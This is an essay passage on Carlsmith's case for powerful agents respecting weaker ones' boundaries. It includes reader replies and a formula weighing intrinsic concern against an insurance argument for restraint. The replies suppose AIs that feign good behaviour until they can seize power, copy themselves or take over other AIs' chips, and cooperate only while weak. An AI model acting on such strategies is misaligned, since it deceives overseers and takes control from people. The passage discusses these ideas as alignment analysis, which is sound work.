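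Even freedom to leave is ambiguous for a digital mind. It would normally move by sending a copy to another computer, so unless its owner deleted the original, the copy might be free while the original was not.

### Respecting others for their own sake

Carlsmith argues for a kind of niceness that gives other agents' preferences some weight for their own sake, so the reason for restraint doesn't depend on the strong agent's future. If aliens don't want to die, that is itself a reason not to kill them, even for someone who could easily get away with it. He compares people with Clippy, an imaginary AI that turns everything it can reach, including human bodies, into paperclips. He thinks a powerful enough utilitarian could be just as deadly, because there are more efficient ways to produce pleasure than keeping human bodies alive.

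Covering a being doesn't mean satisfying its every preference, since some people would enjoy torturing others. Carlsmith relies heavily on boundaries, such as those around a person's body, home and property. He imagines a group of kind, law-abiding people whose main interest is making paperclips. Their neighbours may find this pointless, but have no more right to interfere than they would with someone's stamp collection. The neighbours could step in if the group were torturing children or digital minds in private.

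Suppose a group of people honestly earned most of the world's wealth and used it to fill distant galaxies with paperclips, leaving everyone else safe and well provided for. Carlsmith would consider this a catastrophic waste, but very different from killing people to use their atoms. He would extend the same tolerance to peaceful AIs with strange goals, and is open to doing so even if they aren't sentient.

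#### Replies to Carlsmith

Several readers doubted that such restraint would last. One argued that a ruthless agent could behave well whenever its reputation mattered and seize power whenever it could get away with it, so it would tend to outcompete an agent that sincerely respected boundaries. AIs may also need allies less than people do, because instead of winning others over, an AI could copy itself or take over other AIs' chips to run more copies. Another reader replied that AIs could still cooperate by building a successor together, if they handed their resources over to it in small steps.

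Other replies concerned which boundaries count. Parents decide what their children eat and have them vaccinated. People usually distinguish this from abuse by asking whether it does harm, but the answer is often disputed. An AI that enforced boundaries would also encourage people to describe whatever they wanted as a defence of their own boundaries. Someone could exploit the rule by making huge numbers of the simplest entity it protected.

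Another objection was that humans should keep their resources until they understand morality better, because they could share with AIs later but might be unable to take back what they had given. Carlsmith answered that the same reasoning would let a small group of AI developers keep power from the rest of humanity. The objector replied that other people would resist losing power they already had, whereas AIs would be receiving power they had never had. That difference exists today but would shrink as AIs gained wealth and influence.

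Some readers also worried that AIs would return the tolerance only while they were weak, which is the commitment problem again.

#### Whether such an agent would need the security argument

An agent with these values would need the security argument only if the values were too weak. Let *w* be the share of its resources that it would give up simply because others don't want to be harmed, and let *c* again be the cost of restraint. Restraint is worthwhile if

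w + (p × q × d × L) ≥ c.

If *w* is at least as large as *c*, the agent will spare the weak even when it is certain that it is the strongest agent anywhere, a case in which the insurance argument fails. The two reasons can also add up. If *c* is one millionth, *w* is 0.6 millionths and insurance is worth another 0.5 millionths, neither reason is enough by itself, but their total of 1.1 millionths exceeds *c*.

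Other AIs that lacked these values might also restrain themselves because of the security argument, which would make it easier for a nicer agent to survive among them. But the argument can't give an AI these values. Its makers would have to do that, and if they knew how, they would already have solved much of the problem of building a friendly AI.

An agent that cares about others must also decide which others to care about. Carlsmith tentatively suggests looking at how far a being acts as an agent, how sophisticated its thinking is, and whether it would have been a good cooperation partner in other circumstances. By these criteria, humans could be covered even after a superintelligence no longer needed them, but chickens might not be unless the superintelligence also cared about suffering.
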